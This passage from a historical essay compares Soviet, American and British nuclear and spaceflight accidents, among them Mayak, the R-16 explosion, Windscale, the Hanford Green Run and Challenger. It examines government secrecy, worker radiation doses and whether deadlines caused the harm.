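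Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, soon supported him. In 1960 Tumerman had driven between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk and seen a sign telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometers. There were no villages, herds or crops on either side, only the chimneys of destroyed houses. Tumerman distinguished what he had seen from what local people had told him, that an explosion near Kyshtym had killed or injured many people.

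American laboratories then disagreed over the question. In 1979, researchers at Oak Ridge reviewed more than 150 Soviet papers and agreed with Medvedev that there was a vast contaminated area. That year, W. Stratton and colleagues argued in *Science* that an exploding waste tank was very improbable, because engineers could calculate the heat and design reliable cooling. They suggested fallout from weapons tests at Novaya Zemlya, more than 1,000 miles to the north, as the cause instead. They also found it hard to believe that only one person would have discussed an accident on this scale in detail in twenty years, so they were in effect treating the results of Soviet secrecy as evidence against the accident.

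The most detailed rejection came from Los Alamos. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, Soran and Stillman (1982) reconstructed Mayak by comparing it with the American plant at Hanford. They noted that the Techa carried about a thousandth as much water as the Columbia River, which received Hanford's cooling water, so radioactive waste would do far more damage along the Techa's banks. They attributed the dead vegetation to nitric acid from the chemical plant's smokestack. They concluded that years of carelessness, rather than a waste accident, had contaminated the area.

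They were partly right, because Mayak had contaminated the Techa long before 1957. But they treated this as an alternative to the explosion, when both had happened. The blog essay *Soviet nuclear disasters* argues that Stratton and colleagues made a different mistake by assuming that Soviet managers would run a waste store as competently as its engineers could design one. The heat could be calculated, but Mayak's operators had let the cooling fail anyway.

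The government finally admitted the explosion in June 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times, Tass reported a release of 2 million curies, and an official named Nikipelov described a trail 105 kilometers long and 8 to 9 wide. These figures were accurate but understated the accident. The 2 million curies were only the tenth of the release that drifted away from the plant. A trail of that size covers about 900 square kilometers, roughly the area above the safety limit but a small part of the whole contaminated zone. Tass also compared its 2 million curies with 50 million from Chernobyl, which made the Mayak accident look ten times smaller than the full release would have.

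### What the CIA knew, and why it kept quiet

Rabl writes that by 1960 the CIA had a clear picture of the accident from informants and aerial photographs, but kept the accident from the public to protect the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about safety at Hanford. The declassified papers support only part of this account.

The CIA's first known report dates from 23 May 1958. Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently mentioned an accidental atomic explosion that spring, and the most widely accepted version was that several score people had died. The 1961 informant put the explosion in March 1958 and could not tell whether it was nuclear or chemical. The agency plainly knew that something serious had happened near Kyshtym, but these reports do not show that it knew what had happened.

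In November 1977 the CIA gave 14 documents to an American citizens' group that had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported that month that three of the 14 were press items and that the agency had withheld another 15. Its formal reasons for withholding them were national security, the protection of intelligence sources, and personal privacy. The CIA may therefore have known more than the released papers show.

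The best evidence of the CIA's motive is *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memo to the agency's director. A panel of nuclear advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories. The memo recommended against it because Americans were arguing fiercely about nuclear power and waste storage, and the CIA might "get caught in the middle of this one."

By 1978 the agency wanted to stay out of the nuclear debate, but that is different from protecting the industry, and it does not explain the previous twenty years of silence. The memo also described a massive explosion in a waste store as "a scientifically incredible event," so whoever wrote it was not hiding a waste explosion he believed had happened.

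American intelligence also said nothing about the R-16 explosion. The Space Review notes that an American reconnaissance satellite photographed the damaged pad in November 1960, and an intelligence officer later told Oberg that the scorched area was "tremendous." Disclosing that explosion would not have hurt the nuclear industry. The agency's usual practice of protecting its sources seems enough to explain its early silence about both explosions, though other motives may have played a part.

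### Who could ask questions

Once Medvedev's story was public, Americans could use it to question their own government. In December 1977 Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, asked the Department of Energy what the accident implied for the storage of American waste. The department replied that in its safety analyses it had "been unable to conceive of a credible accident" caused by exploding waste. It was wrong, partly because Soviet secrecy kept it from seeing Mayak's records, which would have shown how a tank could explode.

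Nobody in the Soviet Union could do the same. When American nuclear regulators visited in 1978, they showed their hosts a *New York Times* article about the accident. Each time, the Soviet officials replied that they knew nothing of such incidents and dealt only with peaceful power plants. They may have been lying, but it would be worse if they were telling the truth, because officials responsible for civilian reactors would then never have heard of the country's worst nuclear accident.

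The Soviet program did share its findings when a partner needed them. Oberg reports that during preparations for the joint Apollo-Soyuz flight of 1975, Soviet engineers told their American colleagues about the air leak that had killed the Soyuz 11 crew. The Soviet press had still not published this by 1988. NASA, whose astronauts were about to work alongside a Soyuz crew, could refuse to fly, which gave it leverage that the villagers along the Techa lacked.

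### Punishments and reforms

| Accident | Who took the blame | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayak, 1957 | The minister, Slavsky, blamed the head and chief engineer of the radiochemical plant | The first official limit for strontium in food, in May 1958 |
| R-16, 1960 | Brezhnev said that the inquiry would punish nobody, though Chertok names one man held responsible | A fire brigade and tighter control of people near rockets |
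| Soyuz 11, 1971 | General Kamanin lost his post | Pressure suits and crews of two |
| Plesetsk, 1980 | Investigators blamed the ground crew | A second inquiry identified the faulty valve in 1981 |

The government did not consistently blame the people who had made the important decisions. Kamanin, whose dismissal it never explained, was responsible for the cosmonauts, not for the valve that killed them. Slavsky, whose ministry set Mayak's production targets, remained minister until 1986.

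Not punishing those responsible may have helped the R-16 inquiry. Khrushchev's son recalled that his father told the investigators not to rush to judgment. They traced the fire to both the design of the control system and the order in which the crew did its work. The Plesetsk inquiry blamed the crew and missed a hardware fault. This contrast fits the idea that people are more candid when they do not fear punishment, but two cases are weak evidence. The R-16 investigators also had surviving witnesses and an undisturbed control panel, which General Matrenin had shouted at his men in the bunker not to touch so that investigators could see the switch positions.

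Brezhnev could forgive the survivors quietly because no victim's family, newspaper or court was in a position to object. Their candor did not require secrecy, since an inquiry can protect people who admit mistakes and still publish its findings.

### What worked in secret

The closed system did correct some of its failures. Mayak, for example, reduced its workers' radiation doses without public pressure. One reason may be self-interest, since overexposure deprived the plant of trained staff it needed. Moving villagers, which did nothing for production, took years. Soviet doctors also examined people exposed to the 1957 fallout and kept the results, which later allowed researchers to study cancer among them.

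Soviet factories also had to satisfy outside inspectors. In a 2018 article on Russian launch failures, Oberg describes teams of military officers with engineering training who checked space hardware against state standards. The former cosmonaut Yuri Baturin told a Russian news agency that manufacturers began setting their own standards after the Soviet collapse and chose ones they could meet. Oberg adds that more manufacturing errors appeared after the military inspectors left.

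This is evidence of accountability inside the Soviet system, though the decline had other causes, since experienced engineers were also retiring and young ones were leaving for better pay. The inspectors were independent of the factory but worked for the customer, so they could catch bad parts but were in a weak position to resist a commander in a hurry. Military officers had accepted the first R-16 with its faults unresolved.

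### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a military site near the village of Nyonoksa, in Russia's far north, killed five employees of the state nuclear agency. Radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk rose to up to 20 times its normal level for about half an hour. At about 4:30 that afternoon, three injured men arrived at a civilian hospital in Arkhangelsk, naked and wrapped in plastic. Nobody told the staff that the patients were radioactive, according to *Russian Doctors Say They Weren't Warned Patients Were Nuclear Accident Victims* (Gershkovich and Sauer, 2019).

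The reporters' sources were four doctors and another medical worker, all anonymous, who had not treated the men but knew colleagues who had. Three of the doctors said tests later found radioactive cesium in a colleague's muscle tissue. A British radiation expert told the reporters that thoroughly washing the patients would have prevented such exposure. As in 1960, officials did not give a hospital treating accident victims basic information that they could have provided.

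The *Moscow Times* published the doctors' account eight days after the explosion, whereas *Ogonyok* took 29 years to report on the R-16 disaster. But security officers had already asked the staff who treated the men to sign non-disclosure agreements and had deleted the hospital's records of the case. One doctor said that without documents, the staff could not take anyone to court even if they wanted to.

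## Did the United States and Britain do better under similar pressure?

The United States and Britain also built plutonium plants in secret and in a hurry. The first reactor at Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington state, started up in September 1944, when its builders thought they might be racing Nazi Germany. Britain's first plutonium reactor started up in 1950 at Windscale, on the Irish Sea. The Americans had stopped sharing nuclear information after the war, and the British government wanted its own bomb by 1952. Windscale is now part of the Sellafield site, and most studies of its workers use that name.

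All three plants irradiated uranium in graphite reactors and dissolved it in acid, so their workers and neighbors faced similar dangers.

### Worker doses at three plutonium plants

The 22,377 Mayak workers studied in *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* received an average external dose of 0.43 gray. *Cancer mortality and morbidity among plutonium workers at the Sellafield plant* (Omar, Barber and Smith, 1999) reports a total of 1,352 sieverts among 10,382 radiation workers, an average of 0.13 sievert. The American average is about 0.02 sievert, for workers at Hanford, three other nuclear sites and a naval shipyard combined.

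| Workforce | Average external dose over career (millisieverts) | Multiple of the American average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayak, started 1948–53 | 690 | 35 |
| Mayak, whole cohort | 430 | 22 |
| Sellafield, radiation workers | 130 | 6.5 |
| Hanford and four other American sites | 20 | 1 |

Gaps in the American records are too small to change this picture. *Ionizing Radiation and Mortality Among Hanford Workers* (2002) reports that 8% of the annual dose records were missing and estimates that they would have added about 19 sieverts to the workers' combined dose. That averages less than one millisievert for each of the 33,459 employees.

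The difference was larger still for plutonium inside the body. Omar and colleagues' totals imply an average liver dose of about 4.6 milligrays for the 4,609 Sellafield workers with plutonium estimates. At Mayak the average was 685 milligrays for workers who started in 1948–53 and 15 for those who started in 1973–82. Testing sick workers may have raised Mayak's averages, but hardly by a factor of a hundred.

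American and Soviet dose limits differed much less than the doses workers received. In the late 1940s, American experts recommended a limit of about 0.15 sievert a year for workers, according to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Mayak's limit was twice that until 1953 and the same afterward, but most of its radiochemical staff exceeded the limit in the early years.

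The difference between dictatorship and democracy does not alone explain worker doses. Sellafield's average was proportionally closer to Mayak's than to the American average. Even including employees with no recorded exposure, Sellafield's average was 94 millisieverts, nearly five times the American figure. People who started at Mayak between 1964 and 1972, still under Soviet rule, averaged 88 millisieverts.

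Omar and colleagues found that Sellafield's workers died of cancer at a rate 5% below the national rate. This is weak evidence of safety, because Mayak's workers also died at lower rates than other Russians. If the risk per gray at Mayak applied at Sellafield, radiation would have raised deaths there from cancers outside the lungs, liver and bones by about 1.6%, compared with about 5% at Mayak.

### Iodine from Hanford

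Hanford's managers protected their workers better than they protected the people living nearby. When the plant dissolved uranium slugs in acid, radioactive iodine-131 escaped up the chimney. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution was to wait before dissolving the slugs. A quarter of it remains after 16 days and less than a two-thousandth after 90.

During the war, Hanford's operators were in too much of a hurry to wait that long. ACHRE, a committee that investigated American radiation experiments for President Clinton, reports that the plant released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine between 1944 and 1947. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies* puts the total over more than forty years at over 750,000 curies, so about nine-tenths came from the first four years.

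In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency created by Congress, took over from the army. Its safety advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." By 1949, longer cooling of the fuel and the scrubbers and filters introduced from 1948 had cut daily iodine releases to a thousandth of their wartime peak. Hanford also had a safety department, the Health Instrument Divisions, with day-to-day authority over when operators could process fuel. At Mayak, managers kept medical staff out of the main workshops until the end of 1952.

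On the night of 2–3 December 1949, the commission and the Air Force suspended these precautions for an experiment called the Green Run. American aircraft had just detected the first Soviet bomb test, and the Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants too. To imitate a less careful Soviet plant, the operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and turned off the scrubbers.

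The Green Run at Hanford released about 7,800 curies of radioactive iodine, twice the predicted amount, and a later recalculation raised this to 11,000. The weather was also worse than planned. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* describes how the cloud lingered near the plant and iodine settled on vegetation from near the Canadian border to southern Oregon. Some animals had 80 times the permitted amount in their thyroids. Jack Healy, a Hanford safety official, said he decided to go ahead and recalled no Air Force pressure, but another official told GAO that the Atomic Energy Commission had not wanted to proceed and the Air Force overruled it.

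The experiment added only about 1% to Hanford's iodine releases and probably did little harm. But it was reckless, because nobody yet knew that children would get most of their dose from milk. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, reported that month that the safety staff would resist repeating it.

Nobody warned the people downwind, which was normal practice at Hanford. During the war General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, refused to allow a practice evacuation because it would have endangered secrecy. In 1946 a Hanford biologist named Karl Herde visited farms with two security agents, who introduced him as an expert from the Department of Agriculture. He told farmers he was testing their animals' general health while he secretly measured the iodine in the animals' thyroids. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia might have to close to fishing, but Hanford published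 no figures on contaminated fish until many years later, partly to avoid bad publicity and partly because the figures might reveal how much plutonium it made.

The Green Run stayed secret until 1986. Local journalists and a citizens' group, the Hanford Education Action League, then went through newly declassified records and told the public about the wartime releases as well. Researchers later examined 3,440 people born near Hanford in the 1940s, whose average thyroid dose was about 0.17 gray, and found no more thyroid disease among those with higher doses. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the dose estimates, like those at Mayak, contain errors shared by many people in the study. Zhang and colleagues mention the total release, the weather and where cows grazed as sources of such errors.

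### The fire at Windscale

Windscale's reactors, called piles, were blocks of graphite with uranium in horizontal channels. Fans blew air through them and up two chimneys more than 120 meters tall. The schedule was tight from the start. In August and September 1950, staff trimmed a million aluminum cooling fins by hand in three weeks because the metal was absorbing too many neutrons, according to the official historian Lorna Arnold, quoted by Lowry (2017). Windscale produced its first piece of plutonium in March 1952, and Britain tested a bomb that October.

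By then its designers had made one expensive concession to safety by adding filters to the chimneys. In 1947 a young physicist, Terence Price, worked out what a fire would do if the air went up the chimneys unfiltered. The head of the design committee told him not to be silly, so Price went to John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's nuclear research center. Cockcroft insisted on filters after a trip to the United States, when the chimneys were already so far along that the builders had to put the filters at the top. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the engineers called them "Cockcroft's follies." Price was a junior scientist, but he had found a powerful insider who would listen, which nobody managed to do at the R-16's launch pad.

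Once America and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, the British government wanted one too. Building one required tritium, and Sun notes that the piles were not designed to make it. Operators made it by irradiating cartridges of lithium and magnesium, two metals that burn easily, in a reactor cooled by a strong flow of air.

The fire began with routine maintenance. Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy. If the graphite gets hot enough, the atoms slip back and release that energy as heat. Windscale's operators therefore heated the graphite from time to time to release the energy before too much built up. This procedure was called a Wigner release, after the physicist Eugene Wigner.

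On 8 October 1957, nine days after the Mayak explosion, operators carrying out the eighth such release applied nuclear heating a second time while parts of the graphite were still getting hotter. An inquiry under Sir William Penney, who led Britain's bomb design, concluded that this second heating was the main cause of the fire. It had probably split one or more fuel cans, exposing uranium that then began to burn. Penney could not rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge had caught fire first, and Arnold later judged that the precise cause was still unclear.

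The operators had too few instruments for the job because the piles' designers had not known about Wigner energy. Their written guidance was a memo of fewer than a hundred words. In both accidents that autumn, at Mayak and Windscale, men were managing dangerous heat without reliable measurements of it. Britain's demand for plutonium and tritium helps explain why the piles were still running in this condition, but no known deadline accounts for the second heating.

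Tom Tuohy, the deputy works manager, left his radiation badge behind so that nobody could send him home for exceeding the dose limit, just as some of Mayak's workers had done. About 120 fuel channels were on fire. His crew tried to push out the burning fuel with steel rods, then pumped in carbon dioxide, which did little. Finally they used water, knowing it might cause an explosion. The fire went out only when Tuohy also shut off the fans that were feeding it air.

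The Windscale fire released an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 curies of iodine-131. Hanford had released over 45,000 curies of it a month in 1945. British authorities stopped milk sales from 17 nearby farms within days, and soon extended the ban to an area of 500 square kilometers. People living along the 1957 fallout trail from Mayak, by contrast, ate contaminated grain for months.

Britain had an easier task because people could avoid most of the iodine by going without local milk for a few weeks, whereas Mayak's strontium lasted for decades. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, paid farmers £60,000 for the lost milk. Batten (2011) describes this as the first time a Western democracy had to work out compensation for radiation damage. Making the milk into cheese and storing it would also have let the iodine decay, but according to a blog post by Devanney, officials rejected this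 because they feared how it would look.

A common estimate of the total dose from the Windscale fire is 2,000 person-sieverts, compared with about 2,600 for the Mayak explosion, so the projected number of cancer deaths is similar. But the Windscale dose was spread thinly across Britain and Europe, and nobody outside the plant received close to the half a sievert received by people in the three villages nearest Mayak. Devanney cites a 2016 study by McNally and colleagues, which found slightly more thyroid cancer among Cumbrians who were young at the time of the fire, and the same increase among those born in 1959–63, after the iodine was gone.

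### What Macmillan published and what he kept back

Penney's team interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October. The Authority wanted to publish the report in full, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused. He was negotiating to renew nuclear cooperation with the United States. The radiation scientist Richard Wakeford says Macmillan feared that the failings it described could put the negotiations at risk (quoted in Davies, 2017, *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*). The full text stayed secret until 1988.

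On 8 November Macmillan told Parliament that he was anxious to give the country "the fullest possible information," and presented a less technical version. In the exchange, recorded in Hansard (1957), members asked about compensation and whether later reports would be public, and one asked for an independent committee to investigate any future accident. Macmillan answered that nearly all the real experts worked for the Authority, so even in Parliament the critics depended on insiders for the facts.

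In his published version, Macmillan blamed the accident partly on poor instruments and partly on errors of judgment by unnamed staff. Newspapers looked for culprits, and at least one named a man who had not been there. Arnold rejected this criticism of the staff in her history of the fire, according to Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out*. As in the Soviet investigation of the 1980 Plesetsk explosion, the operators took more of the blame than those who had equipped them badly.

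Britain's reforms after the Windscale fire went further than any after the Mayak explosion. Neither pile ran again, although Britain could give them up more easily because it had started newer plutonium reactors next door in 1956. In 1960 the government created a Nuclear Installations Inspectorate with the power to license reactors. Ronald Gausden, who had been in charge of the piles on the day of the fire, joined it and later became chief inspector. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) also credits the accident with inspiring later methods for calculating the probability of reactor accidents.

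### Apollo 1 and Challenger

NASA's political deadline was as firm as any Soviet anniversary, because President Kennedy had promised a moon landing by the end of the 1960s. In September 1966 an executive at General Electric, a NASA contractor, warned the manager of the Apollo spacecraft about the danger of fire in a cabin full of pure oxygen. The manager replied that his team had the problem under control. The Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in January 1967.

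NASA investigated the Apollo 1 fire itself, but it published the findings in April 1967, and its leaders had to answer questions in Congress. Senator Walter Mondale brought up an internal review from 1965 that had severely criticized the spacecraft's builder. Engineers designed a hatch that opened in seconds, removed most of the flammable material, and added nitrogen to the cabin air for launch. The next crew flew in October 1968, 21 months after the fire, and NASA still met Kennedy's deadline. The Soviet program held no public inquiry, but it stopped piloted flights for 18 months after Komarov's death and made similarly thorough repairs. On this evidence, publicity made little difference to how carefully engineers fixed a known fault.

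The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven people, after a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters leaked hot gas. *Creating a World Class Safety Culture* (Graves 2020), by Stan Graves, later chief engineer for the boosters, traces the problem back to 1977, when tests showed that the joints opened under pressure. NASA recommended a redesign, but the manufacturer, Thiokol, did not believe the results. Rubber seals in the joints came back damaged from several flights, and each time engineers accepted the damage as within past experience. By July 1985 the program had ordered parts for a better joint, but it kept flying the old one.

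The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying at a seal temperature below 53 °F (12 °C). One NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. A Thiokol executive told a colleague to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and the company approved the launch about two hours after the engineers' warning. When the shuttle launched, the joint was at 28 °F (−2 °C) or colder.

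Graves partly blames the schedule. The program had attempted 13 launches and two ground tests in 15 months, while in most years it launched four to six times. But he does not think the engineers made a good case. They had been calling the joint safe for more than four years, had done little work on cold, and could show only nine instances of damage, two of them at 75 °F. Unlike the officers at the R-16 pad, they could object at a formal meeting, but they still could not stop the launch.

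After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission held public hearings, and NASA grounded the shuttle for almost three years. In his contribution to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman told NASA that "reality must take precedence over public relations" (quoted in Fuller 2021, *Challenger and Chernobyl, Cold War Catastrophes*).

The lesson did not last. In late 2002 Graves attended a flight review where a manager explained why foam breaking off the fuel tank was acceptable. He thought the presentation was terrible but, like everyone else, voted to fly. Two missions later, foam damaged Columbia's wing and seven more astronauts died. Four people died in Soviet spaceflight and fourteen on the American shuttle, so we cannot say that an open society kept its crews safer.

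### Missile accidents with fewer people nearby

American rockets also exploded often in the 1950s and 1960s, but usually with nobody nearby. The first American attempt to launch a satellite, in December 1957, failed when the Vanguard rocket blew up on its pad in front of television cameras, without hurting anyone.

The closest American parallel to the R-16 disaster occurred near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980, when a technician dropped a heavy socket that punctured the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. Like the R-16, the Titan II used hypergolic propellants. The Air Force pulled its crew out of the silo and evacuated nearby residents. The missile exploded more than eight hours after the socket fell. One airman died after his superiors sent him back to the site, and 21 people were injured.

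The Air Force was not always so careful. In August 1965 it had contractors renovate another Titan II silo in Arkansas while the fueled missile stood inside. A fire started and used up the oxygen, and 53 of the 55 workers died, although the missile did not explode. The R-16 explosion killed about 90 people, so the death tolls of the two countries' worst missile accidents were closer than the Damascus accident suggests. In both countries, commanders let large groups work around a fueled missile because emptying it would have been slow.

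### How much did democracy matter?

Kate Brown argues in *Plutopia* (2013) that the two superpowers behaved in similar ways. She compares Mayak's town with Richland, which the American government built for Hanford's employees. Both governments, she writes, gave permanent staff good housing and pay, left much of the dirty work to temporary laborers, prisoners or soldiers, and hid the contamination. She estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies over four decades.

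On secrecy, the dates support her.

| What the government kept secret | Year | Disclosed | Years hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Green Run at Hanford | 1949 | 1986 | 37 |
| The Mayak explosion | 1957 | 1989 | 32 |
| Penney's full report on Windscale | 1957 | 1988 | 31 |
| The R-16 explosion | 1960 | 1989 | 29 |

The Windscale entry is less serious than the others, because the public knew about the fire itself. But the American government hid the Green Run for longer than the Soviet government hid the Mayak explosion.

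Brown's totals in curies make the harm look more equal than it was. Much of Hanford's radioactivity was short-lived material in reactor cooling water, which went into a river about a thousand times larger than the Techa. The children near Hanford received an average of 0.17 gray to the thyroid, equivalent to less than 0.01 sievert to the whole body, compared with an average of 1.4 sieverts in Metlino. Geography explains part of this gap, although Groves had chosen Hanford partly because few people lived nearby.

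Courts, newspapers and legislatures, which other people credit with limiting the damage in the West, mostly acted too late at Hanford. Neighbors began suing the plant's contractors around 1990, and Congress didn't set up a compensation program for nuclear weapons workers until 2000. Hanford made its big cut in iodine releases in the late 1940s, when outsiders knew nothing about them. Congress deserves some credit for that cut because it had put civilians in charge, but Mayak's managers also cut their discharges to the Techa quickly, though mainly by moving the waste to Lake Karachay.

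The Western record is better in cases where the public knew about an accident at once. Within days of the Windscale fire, British officials banned the sale of milk from nearby farms. The farmers received compensation, and members of Parliament were asking questions within a month. The people of Metlino, on the contaminated Techa River, waited years for new homes. Warning them about the river would have cost little, so Soviet poverty is a poor excuse for not doing it. American officials made the same choice at Hanford, where they kept quiet about radioactive iodine releases and contaminated fish when nobody outside knew enough to object.

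Wealth explains more of the difference in worker doses. In 1950 Soviet income per person was about 30% of the American level and 40% of the British. The builders at Hanford could afford spare capacity. They gave the first reactor 2,004 fuel channels, although physicists had asked for only 1,500, and needed the extra ones when an unexpected reaction product began absorbing neutrons. Mayak had too little uranium for a second load, so the managers sent people in to salvage the first by hand.

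Like wealth, timing helps explain the gap in worker doses, but only partly. Hanford was the first plant of its kind, so inexperience should have hurt its workers more than Mayak's, yet their doses were far lower. The Soviet Union did have to catch up with a nuclear-armed rival, whereas by 1947 the United States had a monopoly and could slow down. Britain was a democracy, but it was also behind, and poorer than America. Doses at Sellafield fell between the American ones and Mayak's, which suggests that democracy was not enough to protect workers and that the need to catch up was not enough to explain Mayak's doses. Wealth and catching up probably account for much of the gap, and weak accountability for some of the rest.

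## How much of the harm can be blamed on deadlines?

Comparing countries cannot show how much of the harm deadlines caused, because Mayak's managers were poorly supplied and inexperienced as well as hurried. Individual decisions are better evidence, because for some of them we know what the people in charge understood, what else they could have done, and why they chose as they did.

### The rival explanations

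*Soviet nuclear disasters*, the blog essay on the 1957 explosion, blames first Stalin's insistence on speed, then secrecy, officials' casual attitude to people's health, and neglect of maintenance at the plant. But Stalin had been dead for more than four years when the tank exploded, so his deadlines could have contributed only through the plant and the habits he left behind. Lorenzo von Matterhorn claims more broadly that Soviet rocket launch decisions were at least as much political as technological.

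Researchers who study Mayak's workers more often blame ignorance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high exposures to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials, and *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* adds imperfect technology and protective equipment. Ignorance is a fair explanation for the cancers, since almost nobody at Mayak in the late 1940s knew how much cancer radiation would cause. It is a less convincing explanation for the very high doses, because managers let workers exceed limits that already existed. According to Medvedev, Mayak got its own health regulations only in 1949, after several people had received lethal doses.

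Postwar shortages made many of the choices harder, but their effects are difficult to separate from those of haste. Mayak lacked uranium for a second reactor load only until the mines produced enough, so a program with more time would have had less of a shortage.

The state also put a low value on some people's lives. Medvedev quotes A. S. Osipov, a soldier who helped build Mayak, as saying that only convicts with sentences of 10 to 15 years worked on the radiochemical plant's 151-meter chimney. It swayed two or three meters, and Osipov remembered men falling to their deaths every day, which is probably an exaggeration. By his account, the managers chose these men because nobody had insured them, so a later deadline might not have saved them.

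Others blame reckless individuals, above all Marshal Nedelin. According to Smithsonian magazine, there is some justice in naming the R-16 disaster after the man who caused it. Oberg writes on Encyclopedia Astronautica that Nedelin violated all safety standards by ordering technicians onto the pad. Nedelin's conduct made the disaster much worse, but launch-site fires kept killing people long after his death. Abiin and colleagues argue that the same cultural and political influences endangered later Soviet programs.

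### Perrow and Vaughan

Two American sociologists have offered explanations that depend less on who is in charge. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

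The R-16's second-stage engine ignited on the ground because of a backup command that its designers had added to make the engine more reliable in flight. The escape rocket that set an uncrewed Soyuz on fire in December 1966 is an even clearer case of a precaution causing an accident, since it was a safety device.

Perrow's main critics say he defined complexity and coupling too vaguely for his theory to be tested. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins also argued in 1999 that it applies to very few accidents, because most disasters follow warnings that managers could have acted on. There were several warnings in the day before the R-16 exploded, and the waste tank at Mayak was loosely coupled, since it heated up over weeks or months.

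Vostok, Gagarin's spacecraft, is a partial counterexample to Perrow. It contained more than 6,000 transistors, about 800 relays and switches and about 15 kilometers of cable. Its managers had planned to launch a cosmonaut in December 1960, but two uncrewed flights failed that month and they waited until April. All six cosmonauts who flew in Vostok survived their flights. Six flights are too few to prove much, since even with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each, all six would succeed about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). But the delay shows that managers could respond to failures in a complicated machine, even with the Americans close behind.

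In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan concluded that the NASA managers who approved the space shuttle's launch had mostly followed their own rules and had not knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She described a "normalization of deviance", in which people see a known fault do no harm, accept it, and then accept slightly worse faults by comparison.

Perrow objected that Vaughan had replaced power with culture. He argued that managers with a schedule to keep had overruled worried engineers, and that calling this a shared culture hid the difference between the two groups. His objection applies even more strongly to the R-16 launch pad, where Nedelin reportedly called a general a coward for suggesting that he sit farther away. Normalization, as Vaughan describes it, also requires repetition, and nobody had fueled an R-16 before. Her idea fits better at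 Mayak, where workers exceeded the dose limit year after year, and in the Soyuz program, where crews flew without pressure suits until three men died.

### A test for blaming a deadline

An accident should be blamed on a deadline if the people in charge knew of the hazard, had a safer option, and refused it to save time. The last condition needs evidence, such as a document or a witness's account. Without that evidence, we could blame haste for anything that went wrong in a hurried program.

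In the table, "strong" means a case meets all three conditions. "Partial" means managers had good reason to suspect a hazard and could have done something safer, but the record does not show that they rejected the safer option to save time. "Weak" means managers misjudged the hazard and nothing links their decision to a deadline.

| Case | Did they know of the hazard? | Safer option | Did they refuse it to save time? | Case against the deadline |
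| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor repair, 1949 | Yes, at least Kurchatov did | Drop the uranium slugs into the pool | Yes, to avoid losing uranium and plutonium production | Strong |
| Techa discharges, 1950–51 | They suspected it by April 1950 and had measurements by summer 1951 | Send the waste to Lake Karachay | No record of a refusal | Partial |
| Waste tank explosion, 1957 | They thought the tank was stable | Restore the cooling or add water | No record of a refusal | Weak |
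| R-16, 1960 | Yes, they knew of the leak and the electrical faults | Drain the tanks before repairs | Yes, Nedelin refused | Strong |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | They knew the craft was unreliable, but not that the parachutes were | Another uncrewed flight | Pressure to launch, but the recorded reasons are mainly technical | Partial |

The evidence on the reactor repair comes largely from the Mayak veteran Arkadii Kruglov. Holloway (2004), reviewing Kruglov's book *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, credits him with the first detailed account of how the industry began. Kruglov spent many years in that industry, so he had little reason to invent a story that made its founders look callous. The government's deadline had already passed when the reactor was repaired, so the program's leaders were trying to limit a delay.

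The 21 worst months on the Techa all came after the first bomb test, so the pressure was an ongoing demand for plutonium, with no specific deadline that we know of. Nobody seems to have proposed Lake Karachay until August 1951, and once the commission chose it, the plant switched to it within a couple of months. The managers could have made the same change in 1950 without losing much production.

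The 1957 explosion gets the lowest grade for blame on deadlines, even on the account that makes the plant look worst. *Soviet nuclear disasters* quotes James Mahaffey, who wrote a history of nuclear accidents, as saying that a cooling pipe broke in 1956 and the engineers turned off the water because digging up the tank would have been a lot of work. If so, they did it to save labor, and there is no sign that a deadline forced them to. Mahaffey adds that Mayak built the tanks partly to keep plutonium that its crude process had failed to extract, so the demand for plutonium did help create the hazard.

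The evidence for blaming deadlines for the Soyuz 1 disaster falls just short of a strong grade because the managers had an argument for flying a crew. After the first Soyuz flight in November 1966, Mishin decided that two craft could dock more easily with cosmonauts aboard and that another uncrewed double flight was unnecessary. RussianSpaceWeb notes that the developers of the automatic docking system objected, while Kamanin strongly agreed with Mishin. Mishin may well have believed his argument, but it also supported the fastest way to get a crew into orbit. Komarov may therefore have died because of haste, though the documents do not quite prove it.

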